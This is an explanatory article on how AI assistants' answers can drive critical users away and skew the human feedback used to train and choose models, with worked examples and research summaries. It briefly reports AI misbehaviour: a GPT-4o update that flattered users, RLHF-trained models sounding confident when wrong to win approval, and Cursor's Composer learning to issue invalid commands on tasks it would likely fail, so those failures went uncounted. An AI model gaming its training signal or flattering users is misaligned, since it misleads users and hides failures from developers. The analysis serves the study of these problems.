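# How AI Answers Can Select Less Critical Judges: Selection Bias in Human Feedback

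## What does it mean for AI answers to select their own judges?

Companies that build AI assistants learn what counts as a good answer partly from people. They pay raters to compare answers, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and track who keeps using the product. But bad answers can make users leave. If those who leave are mostly the ones who would have objected, the company gets more favorable feedback than its answers deserve, and training on that feedback will produce more answers like the ones that drove those users away. This is selection bias, in which the people observed differ systematically from the people one wants to know about.

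Suppose Ruth and Dan each ask an assistant about the same plan for a meal-delivery business, in which each delivery costs more than the customer pays. The assistant praises the plan as bold and well thought out. Ruth does the sums, notices the problem, decides the assistant's praise is worthless, and cancels her subscription without rating the answer. Dan is delighted, clicks thumbs up, and returns the next day to ask about packaging. The company records Dan's approval and return visit, but nothing links Ruth's cancellation to the business plan. Dan's click then helps shape the next version of the assistant, and the company never learns about the flaw Ruth found.

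AI answers "select" judges only in the sense that they affect who stays in the judge pool (the people whose ratings, votes or usage a developer learns from at a given time). The assistant's answer caused Ruth to leave the pool and Dan to stay, though nobody chose between them.

### How human judgement gets into a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict very large amounts of text, then adjusts its behaviour in a phase called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training method that trains the model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. First, people give feedback on sample answers. Second, the developer uses that feedback to train a reward model, also called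 a preference model, to predict how much people will like an answer. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In their notation the feedback on an example $x_i$ is

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the human and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. Casper and colleagues warn that this simple framing departs from reality in several ways. For present purposes the trouble is that $\mathcal{H}$ carries no date. In a product that people can quit, $\mathcal{H}$ is whoever is still around, and who is still around depends on what earlier versions of the model told them.

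The judgements come from several sources. The traditional one is the paid comparison, in which a rater converses with the model, sees two candidate answers and chooses one. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a smallish contract for such data as costing about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks. It also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

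Ordinary users give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate rating such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a choice between two answers shown side by side. According to Lambert, companies train on these ratings for some products and only use them to compare models for others. OpenAI has done both, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs data among the rewards used to train a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because it flattered users.

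Engagement signals are behaviour interpreted as approval, such as returning the next day, continuing a conversation, or keeping the code that an assistant wrote. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer directly on such behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe serving a version to users, turning their responses into rewards, and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is a fair point about programmers, who soon find out whether the code runs, but it holds only while the less forgiving users keep using the product.

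Human judgement also decides which models the public gets, even when developers don't train on it. In an A/B test, a developer gives a candidate model to a small share of users and compares its results with the existing model's. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A company could remove every user click from its training data and still release whichever candidate most pleased the users who had stayed.

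### How much human feedback still counts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes up a smaller share of language model training than it used to. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called it the central method for refining leading language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook he keeps revising, now treats it as one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, in documents called a "constitution" or "model spec", for example, and have other AI models grade answers against them. AI judges are also cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs roughly one to ten dollars and an AI judge's label less than a cent.

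Human feedback, however, "continues to play a central role" in post-training, even alongside constitutions and synthetic data, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude whose lead authors work at Anthropic. The balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, so people outside the companies cannot describe that role more exactly.

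It is easier to say where human preferences matter than how much. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says developers use them when there is no right answer to check against, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Losing critics should therefore have little effect on whether a model gets its arithmetic right, and much more on how it handles advice, criticism and praise. Ruth and Dan's business plan involves both, since its arithmetic can be checked but the assistant's mistake was deciding to praise the plan.

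AI judges ought to weaken the effect, since they don't cancel subscriptions as dissatisfied customers may. Paid raters are also partly protected, because they keep working whether or not they like the answers. Feedback from customers, which includes clicks, engagement signals and A/B tests, is more exposed.

### The loop, link by link

The full argument needs four things to be true.

1. Answers affect who stays. Flattering or careless answers put off some users more than others.
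2. Those who stay differ in who rates. Only some of the remaining users click anything, and they need not resemble the silent ones.
3. The ratings shape training or release decisions.
4. The new model repeats the effect, giving more of the answers that put people off, so that the next judge pool is narrower again.

The process stops if any step fails. If critical users complain but stay, because their employer pays or the rival products are no better, the pool of judges keeps its critics. If a developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but ignores them, the pool can narrow without changing the model. A one-time bias is much less worrying than one that reinforces itself, which is why the last item on the list matters so much.

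The idea is older than chatbots. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, started from speech recognition. People with minority accents get worse transcriptions, so more of them give up; the system then has fewer recordings of such accents to learn from and serves the rest of them worse still. They wrote the expected number of users from group $k$ in the next round as

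$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's average loss (how badly the model serves it), $\nu$ is retention, the fraction of users who remain at that level of loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. In one simulation two groups began with 1,000 users each and a model that served both well. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

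Equal treatment at the start is no protection, as a toy case in the same paper shows. Half the users want the answer $-1$ and half want $+1$, the model offers a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. Offering 0 treats both groups equally. But if retention falls as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, this balance is unstable, because the measure of how strongly a small shift in the user mix changes the losses is 4, above the stability limit of about 3.4. One extra user on either side is enough to start the model moving towards that side.

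Newcomers affect the pool of judges as much as leavers do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a "sampling feedback loop" on platforms that recommend content: recommendations affect which users stay active, and therefore which users the platform observes. Its example has 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40 per cent chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the larger group have a 50 per cent chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and a newcomer replaces them. If newcomers resemble the existing users, the smaller group shrinks to a small fraction of the platform. If half the newcomers came from each group instead, the same rates of leaving would produce a stable split of about 45 to 55 per cent. So a finding that critics leave faster would not establish a runaway loop without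 evidence about who replaces them.

Real data on the link between answers and users leaving come mostly from products other than chatbots. *Stay or Stray* (2026), a mathematical study of recommendation systems, reports that users of a commercial music service left at rates that correlated strongly with how well the service matched their preferences. But listeners know at once whether they like a song, while a user flattered by an assistant may never find out that anything was wrong.

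The closest example in language models concerns politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) drew on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans more likely to choose Grok, even when accurate answers earned them money. They then trained pairs of identical open models on synthetic feedback, one copy from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 per cent Republican. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, not an estimate of any real market. After training, the copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of survey questions not used in training. Finally, they simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models, each trained on feedback from its own users. Small initial differences between the models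 grew as each attracted its own audience and learned from it. Shuffling the feedback among the models largely removed the effect.

This supports the claim that the make-up of an audience can change a model, but it does not demonstrate the full loop, for two reasons. First, Törnberg and colleagues say they have not shown users responding to the particular differences that the training produced, so the loop is complete only in simulation. Second, their users sort by party, whereas Ruth and Dan sort by how closely they check answers. No study appears to have followed all four links in one working product.

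### Two things it is not

Answers can also mislead the people who judge them, which is a related but separate problem. A reward model learns to predict approval, and people sometimes approve of poor answers. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when wrong, which gets them better ratings. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user where correction or qualification is called for, often works this way. None of this requires a change in who is judging. If the assistant's praise had persuaded Ruth to disregard her own sums, she would have stayed and clicked thumbs up, and the developer would have had a misled judge. Instead, she saw through the answer and left, so the developer lost her as a judge. Helping raters check answers addresses the first problem but not the second, because Ruth had already checked.

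Demographic imbalance among raters is a separate problem from answers selecting their own judges. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about half of the raters on an early project were Filipino or Bangladeshi. That skew may well matter, but it came from hiring and would have been the same whatever the model had answered. There is a loop to worry about only if different answers would have led to a different mix of judges.

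Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which Claude users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that a rising share had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They suggest that the model may have changed, people may have come to trust AI more, or different users may have been giving feedback. The data cannot separate these explanations.

### Careful about what?

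"Careful" and "credulous" are more useful as descriptions of how Ruth and Dan behave on a particular task than of their general character. A careful user's approval depends heavily on whether the answer is right, while a credulous user's depends little on it. This can be measured by taking the chance that a person approves of a right answer and subtracting the chance that they approve of a wrong one. Someone who approves of 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones scores 70 points. Someone who approves of 90 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones scores 5, so their thumbs up is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

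The same person can check code carefully but accept compliments about a poem with little scrutiny. Some evidence suggests that checking varies with the task. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* tracked users' habits across a large sample of conversations with Claude and found less scrutiny when the assistant produced a finished item such as an app or a document. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports drops of 3.1 percentage points for questioning the reasoning, 3.7 for checking facts and 5.2 for noticing missing context. These are modest correlations across conversations, and they do not track individuals from task to task. Still, they fit the idea that a product could keep its careful programmers and lose the people who were careful about advice, while its total number of users barely changed.

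### Ratings that go missing for a reason

Losing ratings is harmless if the loss is unrelated to what the ratings were. If a server fault deleted every tenth rating, for example, the average would stay about the same. Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. De Pasquale and colleagues say that selection bias in recommendation systems causes this, because users choose what to rate.

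*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) studies this problem for language models, where users often leave explicit feedback on no more than a few per cent of interactions. If the chance that a bad answer draws a rating, $r_{\text{bad}}$, equalled the chance that a good one does, $r_{\text{good}}$, the ratings would be a fair sample of the answers. The paper assumes that $r_{\text{bad}} > r_{\text{good}}$, so bad answers are overrepresented in the feedback and the record looks worse than the product is. Cases like Ruth's make the record look better than the product is. Both can happen in one product, if mildly annoyed users click thumbs down while those annoyed enough to quit click nothing, and then even the direction of the error is uncertain. Collecting more clicks from people like Dan does not help, because those clicks contain no information about Ruth.

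Cursor ran into a small, mechanical version of this problem when training its model Composer. Its engineers at first discarded any training example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its software tools, so failures that began with an invalid command never counted against the model. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned from this training to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures, which they could do because the examples were still in their logs. The same fix doesn't work for users who have cancelled, because they leave no ratings to restore.

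## How can approval rise when nobody has changed their mind?

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, half of them careful and half credulous about a certain kind of question. The assistant can give answer A, which is accurate, or answer B, which is flattering and has a serious flaw. Careful users approve of A 80 per cent of the time and of B 20 per cent. Credulous users approve of A 60 per cent of the time and of B 90 per cent. These numbers and the retention rates below are made up.

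Among all users, A wins by 70 per cent to 55. The company ships B anyway, perhaps because an early test sampled unrepresentative users. Each month after that, 60 per cent of the careful users and 95 per cent of the credulous users stay. Nobody joins, and nobody's taste changes. Every month the company asks the remaining users to judge both answers again.

| Months after launch | Careful users | Credulous users | Careful share | Approve of A | Approve of B |
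|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 300 | 475 | 39% | 68% | 63% |
| 2 | 180 | 451 | 29% | 66% | 70% |
| 3 | 108 | 429 | 20% | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 65 | 407 | 14% | 63% | 80% |

A still leads after one month, but B is ahead after two. Approval of B rises from 55 to 80 per cent in four months, although no individual likes it more than at launch. This is a composition effect, in which the average changes because it is taken over a different group of people. If the company could still reach all 1,000 original users, 70 per cent would approve of A and 55 per cent of B, as at launch.

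The tipping point takes a line of algebra. If $c$ is the careful share of the users, the two approval rates are

$$A = 80c + 60(1-c) = 60 + 20c, \qquad B = 20c + 90(1-c) = 90 - 70c,$$

and B leads when $90 - 70c > 60 + 20c$, which means $c < 1/3$. Put another way, each careful user favours A by 60 points and each credulous user favours B by 30, so two credulous users cancel one careful one.

The reversal requires credulous users to prefer the flattering answer. If they just failed to check, and approved of both answers 90 per cent of the time, B's rating would still rise as careful users left, but A's lead would shrink towards zero and B would never overtake A. The gap in retention can be quite small, though. With no newcomers, B would still overtake A in the thirteenth month if 90 per cent of careful users stayed each month instead of 60.

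### Complaining and leaving

Careful users may complain before they leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A thumbs down is a small act of voice, and cancelling a subscription is exit.

To add voice to the example, suppose careful users rate three times as often as credulous ones. At launch the ratings now favour A by 75 per cent to 37.5, a much stronger warning than before. Two credulous ratings still cancel one careful rating, but it now takes six credulous users to cancel one careful user, so the tipping point falls from a careful share of one third to one seventh. The share drops below one seventh in month four, when B leads by 67 per cent to 66. Tripling the careful users' ratings delays the reversal by two months but can't prevent it,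 because the multiplier stays fixed while the group loses 40 per cent of its members every month.

Hirschman also saw that the customers who leave first may be the ones whose complaints would have been most useful. A price rise drives away people who were barely willing to pay, but a fall in quality can drive away those who valued the product most, because they care most about its quality. In one of his examples, when a public school declines, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have fought hardest to improve the public school.

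He added that demanding customers leave first only when something better is available, usually at a higher price. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, they have reason to stay longest. Ruth, who spotted the flaw in the meal-delivery plan, could take her sums to an accountant. Someone with no accountant and no better assistant might stay and keep clicking thumbs down.

There is some evidence that whether dissatisfied customers leave (exit) or complain (voice) depends on their alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled complaint as part of a continuing relationship between firm and customer, and predicted more of it in markets that a few firms dominate. They found that tweets to major American airlines increased when service got worse, and increased more where the airline dominated the market. Most people can switch to another AI assistant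 in a minute, so on this model they should complain less and leave silently more often, but the airline data can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users do either.

### Filtering people before they arrive

Selection can start before anyone becomes a user. The best-known argument of this kind is in Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), which asks why scammers keep telling a story that most people recognise as a scam. Sending a million emails is cheap, but coaxing money out of each person who replies takes weeks, and a sceptic who replies and then backs out wastes that work. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Nigerian Scammers Say They're From Nigeria*, Herley reasons that a scammer cannot observe gullibility and so does best by getting gullible people to identify themselves. An absurd letter achieves this because almost everyone else deletes it.

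In Herley's model, if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number the scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. When victims are rare, then, a scammer gains a lot from an easy way to filter out people who seem promising but won't fall for the scam.

Umbres points out in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* that Herley counted which countries the emails mention but had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian letters and earn almost nothing, while a few better-written letters do well. Umbres also offers more ordinary explanations for why scammers mention Nigeria. Newcomers copy relatives and friends who made money this way, and a scam set in Nigeria is easier to run from Nigeria, where the scammer can produce local documents or an accomplice posing as an official. He suggests checking whether many scammers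 elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian. That would support Herley's argument, though other explanations would remain.

The argument shows that a message can filter its audience in this way, but it doesn't settle whether scammers profit from the filtering. The filtering itself is what matters for AI products. A scammer who judged his letter only by the people who replied would overestimate how convincing it was. An AI company has no similar reason to filter its users, since a careful subscriber pays as much as a credulous one, but its product can do so unintentionally. If an assistant becomes known for flattery, some careful people will never sign up, and the company's cancellation figures won't include them.

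### What retraining adds

In the worked example, the product never changes and users leave at fixed rates. Real developers retrain their models, so departures can make the product worse for users who are still considering leaving. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple example. Seventy per cent of users want the answer 1 and thirty per cent want 0. The model gives everyone the same answer, 0.7, because that minimises the average squared error. The loss is then 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. Each round, the majority's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. The first increase is 0.04, so the majority becomes 74 per cent of users and the next model answers 0.74. The gap between the two shares grows by a fifth every round, and after five rounds the minority has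 fallen from 30 per cent of users to about 0.2 per cent.

Training can disadvantage a minority without singling it out, because it minimises average loss, which weights each group by its size. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose speech-recognition example started this line of work, worked out when an even balance between groups is stable under such training. It depends on how sharply retention falls as loss rises, and on how much improving the model for one group worsens it for the others. If both effects are strong enough, any small departure from that balance grows.

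The squared-error case, in which an even split was unstable for one particular retention curve, is the milder one. If the loss is the plain distance between answer and wish, the best single answer jumps all the way to the larger group's preference as soon as that group has one extra member, and no retention curve can stabilise the balance. A choice between shipping A and shipping B is just as abrupt, because the company ships whichever answer is ahead rather than a version that is 34 per cent accurate.

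Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) explicitly model newcomers in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. As in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each round group $k$ keeps a fraction $\pi_k$ of its $N_k$ users and gains $\beta_k$ newcomers. They assume that whenever a group's share grows, the retrained model suits that group better and the other group worse. They also start the groups at sizes proportional to their numbers of newcomers, with the user base growing. Under those conditions, once the groups' shares begin to change, they keep changing in the same direction, and the gap in retention widens.

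The theorem applies equally to careful and credulous users. If the company in the example had shipped A, the credulous users would have been the less satisfied half, and the pool might have drifted towards careful people instead. The theorem does rule out a drift that corrects itself.

Zhang and colleagues also show that, in a class of problems where a model sorts people into two categories, the groups settle at a ratio of

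$$\frac{N_a}{N_b} \to \frac{\beta_a}{\beta_b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a},$$

where the retention rates are the ones reached in the long run. The worked example has constant retention, so the same arithmetic applies directly. Let 100 careful and 100 credulous people join every month. The careful group then settles at 100/0.40, or 250 people, and the credulous group at 100/0.05, or 2,000. Careful users end up as one ninth of the total. B's approval is 82 per cent and A's is 62.

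Meanwhile, the company's other figures look healthy. B takes the lead in month three, when the product has 1,018 users, slightly more than at launch. In the long run the user base more than doubles while the number of careful users halves. A now loses even if careful users rate three times as often as others, because they make up only one ninth of users, below the one seventh A would need. A could win only if at least four in five newcomers were careful.

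Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule protects the balance between groups only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. In their simulations, rules that equalised something else, such as the rate of false positives, let one group dominate even when the other had more newcomers. Equalising the loss kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals, because loss drove people out in those simulations. Similarly, a company that made its assistant equally fast and polite for everyone would not keep Ruth, who left because it praised a plan that loses money.

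### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not require knowing who belongs to which group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data as they are. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss over the least favourable reweighting of the data, within limits. In symbols, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\, D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

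where $P$ is the distribution of the data, $\ell$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on an example $Z$, and $Q$ is any reweighted distribution no further than $r$ from $P$ on a standard measure of distance. The developer has to guess the size of the smallest group worth protecting, $\alpha_{\min}$, and sets $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$. For a group that makes up a fifth of users, $r$ is 16.

That radius is large enough for $Q$ to consist entirely of any one group of that size. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss of every such group, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on all of their losses. In practice, the method is a small change to ordinary training. It ignores every example whose loss is below a chosen threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the excess.

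If each group also makes up more than $\alpha_{\min}$ of the newcomers and the worst-case loss stays low enough, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$, so the guarantee extends over time. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that developers would find the condition on the loss hard to verify. They also simulated two groups that began equal. In most runs, accuracy on the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training, while robust training kept it at 80 per cent.

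The researchers also tested the robust method with people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, in mixtures of African-American and Standard American English, and paid 1,000 workers to retype tweets with the systems' help. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a system. In a simulation of repeated retraining based on these answers, the robust method gave users of the minority dialect a median satisfaction of 4.0 out of 5 and retention of 85 per cent, compared with 3.7 and 70 per cent under ordinary training. The majority scored slightly lower on both measures under the robust method. These results are encouraging, but the workers were typing other people's tweets, and retention was measured by a yes-or-no survey question, not by whether anyone actually stopped using a system.

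The remedy does very well on the worked example if the company can tell careful users from credulous ones. The less satisfied group approves of A 60 per cent of the time and of B only 20 per cent, so a rule that protects the less satisfied group picks A at any mix of users. The remedy fails if the company has only unlabelled thumbs up and thumbs down. The least favourable reweighting then puts all the weight on the thumbs down, and at any sensible radius both A and B have enough of those to make this possible, so the two answers tie at total disapproval. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their bound can be loose when the loss is simply right or wrong, as it is with thumbs.

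The method has other limits. It gives extra weight to unhappy people, and a prankster who clicks thumbs down on everything looks like an unhappy minority. It also needs the minority to be in the data. Once a group has almost no chance of appearing there, no algorithm can control how badly the model serves it, so the remedy has to be applied before the critics leave.

Later work has questioned whether the remedy converges when a developer applies it repeatedly. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which the model's answer swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each correction favours one group, which then grows, so the next correction favours the other. However, their calculation picks the worst mix for the previous model and then fits the new model to that mix. The remedy as defined solves for both together, which in this example gives 0 immediately, because the allowed range includes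 an even split, against which no answer does better than 0. The oscillation is therefore a danger for a developer who takes the two-step shortcut, but it does not refute the remedy. Jin and colleagues offer alternatives, such as adding a penalty on each group's squared loss, and prove that these converge when people do not react too strongly to changes in the model.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, object that a round-by-round remedy is short-sighted. If every group shrank to nothing at the same rate, a measure of the disparity between groups would show no problem. They would instead plan the whole sequence of models to keep as many people from every group as possible, and they assume that a user who has left has a small chance of returning each round. In their simulations, planning did better than the round-by-round methods, but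 it needs a usable model of why people come and go, which a company lacks when its users leave silently.

### When the leavers have somewhere to go

So far, people who leave have dropped out of the analysis, but in a market with several assistants they may move to a competitor. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, study users who gradually shift their time towards whichever service suits them better, while each service retrains on its current users and neither side plans ahead. They prove that the total loss over all users and services never rises and that, apart from some fragile exceptions, stable outcomes are segmented, with each group of users at a single service.

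In one of their examples, one language model is better at creative work and another at homework questions, so each may attract more of the prompts it already handles well. Törnberg and colleagues' simulated market, in which the models grew further apart as the political audiences did, fits the same pattern.

Careful users fare better with competition than in the single-company models. Suppose a rival offers answer A. The careful users switch to it and approve of its answers 80 per cent of the time, while the credulous users stay with B and approve 90 per cent of the time. Average approval across the market is 85 per cent, compared with 70 if everyone had received A. The split market is an improvement by the measure that Dean and colleagues use, but it leaves half the users with a seriously flawed answer that they like.

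"Loss" has to mean dissatisfaction here, because dissatisfaction makes people switch. This hardly matters for speech recognition, since a user can see that the transcript is wrong, but a flattering answer can be wrong and still satisfy the user. Each company in the split market also gets ratings that support its own choice, and the maker of B would have to look at its competitor's customers to find evidence against that choice.

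The improvement holds only on average. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups choosing between two services, then repeatedly split a service in two and let everyone readjust. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse served than before.

### When the sample agrees and the population does not

A company that looks only at its current users is treating them as a sample of a larger population, such as everyone who might use the product. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how wrong this can go when predictions change the people they are about. In the worst case, which they call an "empirical echo chamber", the sample changes to confirm the model's predictions while the population changes to contradict them. In their example of a navigation app tested in San Francisco, drivers there could follow the app's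 predictions and make them come true, while drivers in the wider Bay Area do the opposite.

The worked example is milder than this because the original thousand users have not turned against B. Their approval stays at 55 per cent, while approval among current users rises to 80 per cent. Most of the original thousand have left, so they are no longer asked.

Rodemann and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between a model's error on its sample and its error on the population. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, and the other depends on what fraction of the sample changed in response to the model. They apply it to records of 60,147 German jobseekers, 1,816 of whom changed in at least one recorded feature in the two weeks after losing their jobs. Treating those changes as responses to predictions, they get a limit of about 0.3. Ordinary sampling error accounts for about 0.01 of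 that and the reactions for 0.29, which would have barely shrunk with thirty times as many jobseekers.

Under the theory, the first model a developer trains on a reacting sample, fitted before anyone has reacted, has the tightest guarantee for the outside population. Later samples are still useful for measuring how strongly people react. The theory describes the worst case and covers reactions of any kind, so it is not evidence that AI users actually leave in this pattern.

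### When the loop dies out

These models assume that one answer has to serve everyone, which is only sometimes true of AI products. The instability that Hashimoto and colleagues found depends on the model getting worse for one group when it improves for another. An assistant that learns each user's preferences could give Ruth the sums and Dan the praise. Both would stay, so the pool of judges would keep its critics and the loop would stop, but Dan would still have a business plan that loses money on every delivery.

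In the models, leaving also means leaving the whole product, though people can stop using it for just one task. Dean and colleagues allow for this by letting a "group" stand for a type of task. If Ruth kept using the assistant for spreadsheets but stopped asking it for advice, her ratings would still be missing from the feedback on advice.

The gap in leaving rates also has to be large enough. With no newcomers, B eventually wins in the worked example if careful users keep leaving faster than credulous ones, however small the gap. With equal numbers of careful and credulous newcomers, B wins in the long run only if careful users leave at more than twice the rate of credulous ones, or more than six times the rate if careful users also rate three times as often. The example assumed that careful users leave at eight times the rate, 40 per cent a month against 5 per cent. Researchers have measured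 drop-out from a voice assistant, but the relevant ratio here is for people put off by flattery, and it could easily be below two.

The outcome also depends on when the company repeats its comparison. After one month A is still ahead, so a company that acted on the result would switch back to A while 300 careful users remained. After two months B is ahead in the same comparison, run just as honestly, so the company would keep B. From then on, the company will not switch back to A based on the ratings unless it knows enough about who has left to reweight them.

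Finally, the loop weakens when some of the judges cannot leave. Suppose the company also consults a fixed panel with the original half-and-half mix, which prefers A by 15 points. In the version with newcomers, the current users end up preferring B by 20. A then wins only if the panel gets more than about 57 per cent of the weight. If the panel gets a tenth, the company will still choose B every month, even though the panel's results show a preference for A.

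## Do critical users leave and uncritical users stay?

The worked example assumed that careful users leave at eight times the rate of credulous ones, but nobody appears to have measured that ratio for a chatbot. Researchers have measured whether an unhelpful answer keeps people away, which assistant people choose, and who catches an assistant's mistakes. Their results make it plausible that some critics leave, but also suggest that many stay and that flattery appeals to a wide range of people.

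### Leaving a voice assistant

The closest evidence on users leaving comes from Apple. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied the logs of a smartphone voice assistant. They picked one request from each of about 14,000 US users over two weeks in August 2021, and reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the responses helpful. The researchers then looked at how soon each person used the assistant again.

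People who get unhelpful answers may already differ from other users, for example by having older phones or using the assistant less. Xiu and colleagues therefore weighted the two groups to match on device, type of request, quality of the speech transcription, earlier activity and time of day. After this adjustment, an unhelpful answer made people up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to have come back. This effect was largest after about 24 hours and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The researchers suggest that people avoid using the assistant for the same daily task, such as starting navigation to work, for a few days and then forget about the failure.

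That is a pause, which affects the pool of judges much less than a departure would. It also concerns failures that people notice at once, and they may not notice flattery. Meta has found a link between thumbs down and lower retention on its own assistant, but that doesn't show whether the people who left were the careful ones.

### The people who gave up

Xiu and colleagues came closer to answering that question with a second sample of 5,000 users, whom they followed for six months after a major product launch. They classified the roughly 17 per cent who had not used the assistant in the first 60 days as new users.

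The researchers scored each request by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a simple language model predicts its wording. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while a question about the barometric pressure in a particular place scores 27.1. New users who were active for no more than 30 days averaged 10.6, while those active for more than three of the four months of follow-up averaged 7.5. The assistant was also nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to a high-perplexity request as to a low-perplexity one.

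The people who gave up had been asking harder questions, which got worse answers. This part of the study only compares two groups, so it can't establish that the bad answers drove them out. Some people who try odd questions on a new phone may never have meant to keep using the assistant.

Users who make complex requests also aren't necessarily more critical. Someone who asks for the barometric pressure might accept a wrong figure, while someone who asks only about the weather might check whether every forecast was right. But drop-outs and critics both expose an assistant's failures, so the company's data look better when either group leaves.

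In their first month, new users' requests had about 30 per cent higher perplexity than existing users' requests, and the gap then gradually closed. Xiu and colleagues think this happened partly because people with complex requests dropped out and partly because others stayed and learned to ask for things the assistant could do.

If so, these users behaved as Ruth would if she kept using an assistant for spreadsheets but stopped asking it for advice. They would have remained active, but the company would have stopped seeing the kinds of requests its assistant had handled badly.

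### From 60 per cent to 68

Xiu and colleagues also calculated how much the absence of dissatisfied users inflates a survey. Let $s$ be the true share of users who are satisfied, and let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which dissatisfied users are less likely than satisfied ones to be active when the survey goes out. If people returning from a break keep the number of active users steady, their formula simplifies to

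$$\hat{s} = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,\Delta p},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the satisfaction rate that the survey finds.

Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and $\Delta p$ is 0.3. Then 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users are missing when the survey goes out. It reaches 88 people, of whom 60 are satisfied, so the company reports 68 per cent satisfaction.

The researchers' illustration uses a gap of 30 points, about ten times the largest gap they measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, a true rate of 60 per cent would appear as 60.8 per cent, a difference too small for a company to notice.

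The bias would be larger if the gap were permanent. The formula assumes that the people who return have the same mix of opinions as the whole user base, so the error doesn't grow from one survey to the next. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of satisfied users and 91.8 per cent of dissatisfied users stay each month, and that nobody returns or joins. After a year, a true satisfaction rate of 60 per cent would appear as 69 per cent. A small difference between the monthly rates at which the two groups leave can therefore distort the figures as much as a large difference between the rates at which they pause.

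Newcomers would limit the damage from careful users leaving faster. In the worked example, where equal numbers of careful and credulous users join, the flattering answer wins in the long run only if careful users leave at more than twice the rate of credulous ones. If careful users left at 8.2 per cent a month and credulous ones at 5 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.6, too low for the flattering answer to win.

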